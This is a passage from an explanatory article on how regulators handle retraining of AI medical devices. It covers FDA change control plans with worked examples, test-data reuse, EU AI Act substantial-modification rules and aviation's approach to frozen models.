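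The *modification protocol* explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The company sets the pass marks in advance. It compares each new version with both the original and the latest modified version, which helps prevent the gradual decline called bio-creep.

The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. It also covers how each change affects the other changes, the device's other software, and its hardware.

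The FDA divides data into training, tuning and test sets. Tuning data is what machine-learning engineers usually call validation data. Developers should have no access to the test data, which should generally come from several sites that supplied no training or tuning data.

These recommendations are not binding. But a company that departs from its authorised plan can break the law, and a significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application.

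### A feeding-tube detector

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its plan might work as follows, with some details invented.

1. In the description, the company lists two changes. It will retrain the model to raise sensitivity from 85% to at least 90%, and it will support three more types of X-ray machine.
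2. In the protocol, it names the hospitals that will supply new images, explains how radiologists will label them, and says who will keep the test images away from the developers. It also sets a limit on false alarms.
3. In the impact assessment, it considers side effects. For example, more false alarms would push other urgent X-rays down the queue.
4. FDA reviews the plan and authorises it with the device.
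5. A year later, the company retrains the model and runs the planned tests. If the new version passes, the company updates the label, informs users and releases it. If it fails, the company records the failure and keeps the old version.

Suppose the company also uses the same images to train the model to detect a collapsed lung. This change needs a new application even if the model is just as accurate at the new task, because the plan did not include it. Planned retraining can also need a new application, as in another of FDA's examples, where a company retraining ventilator software has to use a different standard for the correct answers, so the plan no longer covers the update. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application too.

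Retraining can also produce an unplanned ability. FDA describes a patient monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable and, after retraining, can also predict instability. The company must submit a new application before it can advertise the predictions, because the plan had no method for testing them.

### A real update, tested on the same patients

Fibresolve is a model that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version and its change plan in 2024. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues describe the second version in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026). Several of them work for the company that makes Fibresolve.

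Version 1 used only CT scans. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the system uses version 1 when any of these is missing. This was a planned update, but the company trained the new model on patients from version 1's development data rather than on data from the system in operation.

The plan required version 2 to meet the original targets of more than 30% sensitivity and more than 80% specificity. Version 2 also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. On 300 patients, sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, so version 2 passed.

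The evidence that it is better is weaker. The two versions disagreed on 10 patients, and the published figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time. (Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a p-value of 1.00, apparently because their test compared how many patients each version flagged, which was 63 in both cases.)

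The 10-point allowance alone would probably have let through a version that found three fewer of the 83 patients with the disease. By a rough calculation, that version would have failed the 30% sensitivity target, because 31 of 83 is not significantly above 30%. A fixed minimum can therefore catch some declines that a comparison with the previous version would allow.

The company had already used the same 300 patients to validate version 1, which Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues list as a limitation. Reusing them once probably did little harm, but the results are now public. Both versions detected only 11.8% of cases among patients with well-preserved lung capacity. If the company designs a third version to fix this weakness and tests it on these patients again, the earlier test results will have influenced the design. The patients' records also date from 2005 to 2018, and FDA asks companies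 how they will keep test data representative of current patients and care.

### How many devices have been retrained

Retraining was rare before change plans became common. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined FDA's public documents on 416 AI devices, up to July 2023, and found that manufacturers had reported at least one update for 101 devices but retraining on new data for only six. The true number may be several times higher, because manufacturers of another 22 devices reported changes to the model without saying exactly what had changed.

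Companies more often added features, and 55 devices gained a new prediction task. Wu and colleagues suggest that companies have a stronger financial incentive to sell new features than to improve an existing model. If so, easier approval alone may not lead to much more retraining.

More recent figures cover devices and plans rather than retraining. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that FDA had authorised 1,247 AI devices by July 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had a change plan. As plans spread, counts based on approval documents will miss more retraining, because an update under a plan does not produce a new approval. Device labels may become a better source, because FDA recommends that they describe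 such updates.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops.

This wording fits the earlier example of a lender whose rejections leave it with few repayment records from one town. It fits less well when a medical warning leads to successful treatment and then looks like a false alarm, because the warning was correct, not biased. The Act's introductory text also describes continued learning as automatic adaptation. Article 15(4) may therefore not cover a locked model that its developer retrains between releases, even though this retraining can create the same feedback loop.

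A high-risk system needs a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Retraining does not require a new assessment if it only makes changes that the developer defined in advance and included in the technical documentation.

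The EU AI Act's approach to future changes resembles FDA's plan but is less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a developer must define those changes. The Act's concept of a substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in the EU's separate medical device rules, so a manufacturer may have to assess the same update in two ways.

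The Act originally set these requirements to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Developers need to check which dates now apply.

### Aviation keeps models frozen

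Aviation regulators have been more cautious about learning in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval, and excludes models that keep learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and treats them as separate problems.

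Retraining a frozen model installed on an aircraft would change the aircraft's approved design. Under long-standing rules in the EU and the US, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and major otherwise. The regulator has to approve major changes, while an authorised manufacturer can often approve minor ones itself.

The effect of retraining therefore matters more than the amount. This principle is sensible, but the effect is hard to predict, so a manufacturer would need good evidence from the whole system before calling a retrained model a minor change.

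### What the rules leave to developers

FDA's guidance is strongest on the parts of retraining that a company can plan and measure, such as separating data, setting pass marks and keeping records. It also covers some interactions between components, saying that companies should consider how a retrained model affects the rest of the device and whether they need to test it alongside other equipment. FDA also asks whether a test on stored data is enough or whether people need to use the device, which is the difference between a component test and a system test. But it does not say when a company must run the system test.

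The impact assessment also covers only one manufacturer's device, so it may miss cases like the simulated hospital where using a kidney-injury model changed the training data for a separate model that predicts death. FDA's 2024 guidance has no specific question about whether a model's earlier predictions changed the outcomes in its new training data.

FDA does ask a related question, which is whether any mistakes in the labels tend to occur in the same cases as the model's mistakes. For example, a radiologist who sees that the feeding-tube software has not flagged an X-ray may look less carefully and miss the same misplaced tube. If that reading becomes the label, the software's error will count as correct.

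FDA asks how a company will stop developers from learning too much about a test set they reuse. It does not limit how often the set is used or require a particular statistical method, such as telling developers only whether an update passed. A company may also repeat a failed test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if someone loaded the wrong files, but it gives the company another attempt.

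Developers can also choose whether to give each hospital its own version. Wu and colleagues trained models to detect collapsed lungs at one hospital and retrained them on 5,000 X-rays from another. On average, AUC rose by 0.075 at the new hospital but fell by 0.176 at the original one. Including X-rays from the original hospital in the retraining might have prevented some of this loss. Separate versions would avoid the loss, and FDA allows them in a plan. However, a company serving 50 hospitals might then need 50 sets of test data.

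Systems built around language models make planning harder, because developers can change much more than the model. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's discussion paper notes that such devices can change through their prompts, retrieval methods, safety filters and the software that connects them. FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That could work well for errors people notice quickly, but less well for harm that nobody records or that a feedback loop hides.

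### Approve the plan or review each version?

The main argument for approving changes in advance is speed. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that a model should be able to improve as real-world data arrives, and that the traditional process wrongly assumes the model will stay the same. Delay can also harm patients if a hospital keeps using a model that misses cases a retrained version would find.

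Advance approval can also stop a company from looking at the results and then choosing the measure on which the new version did best, because the company sets its pass mark before retraining. A fresh review does not automatically prevent this, and it does not solve the problem of reused test sets if the company submits results from the same patients each time.

The argument for fresh review is that a regulator who approves a plan has seen the method but not the model it will produce. The company runs the tests and decides whether the new version has passed. FDA does not intend to re-examine changes that follow an approved plan, even when the company later applies for something else. If the plan's tests missed an important group of patients, every update could pass while the model got worse for that group.

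The case for advance approval is therefore strongest for narrow changes with clear outcomes and new test data, such as supporting another X-ray machine. It is weaker when an update changes how doctors act, because the company would have to predict their responses in its plan. A regulator could combine the two approaches by approving routine updates in advance and requiring a full review every couple of years, as Feng, Emerson and Simon suggested. That review would be most useful if it included patients whose data the company had never used and assessed their health as well as the model's accuracy.
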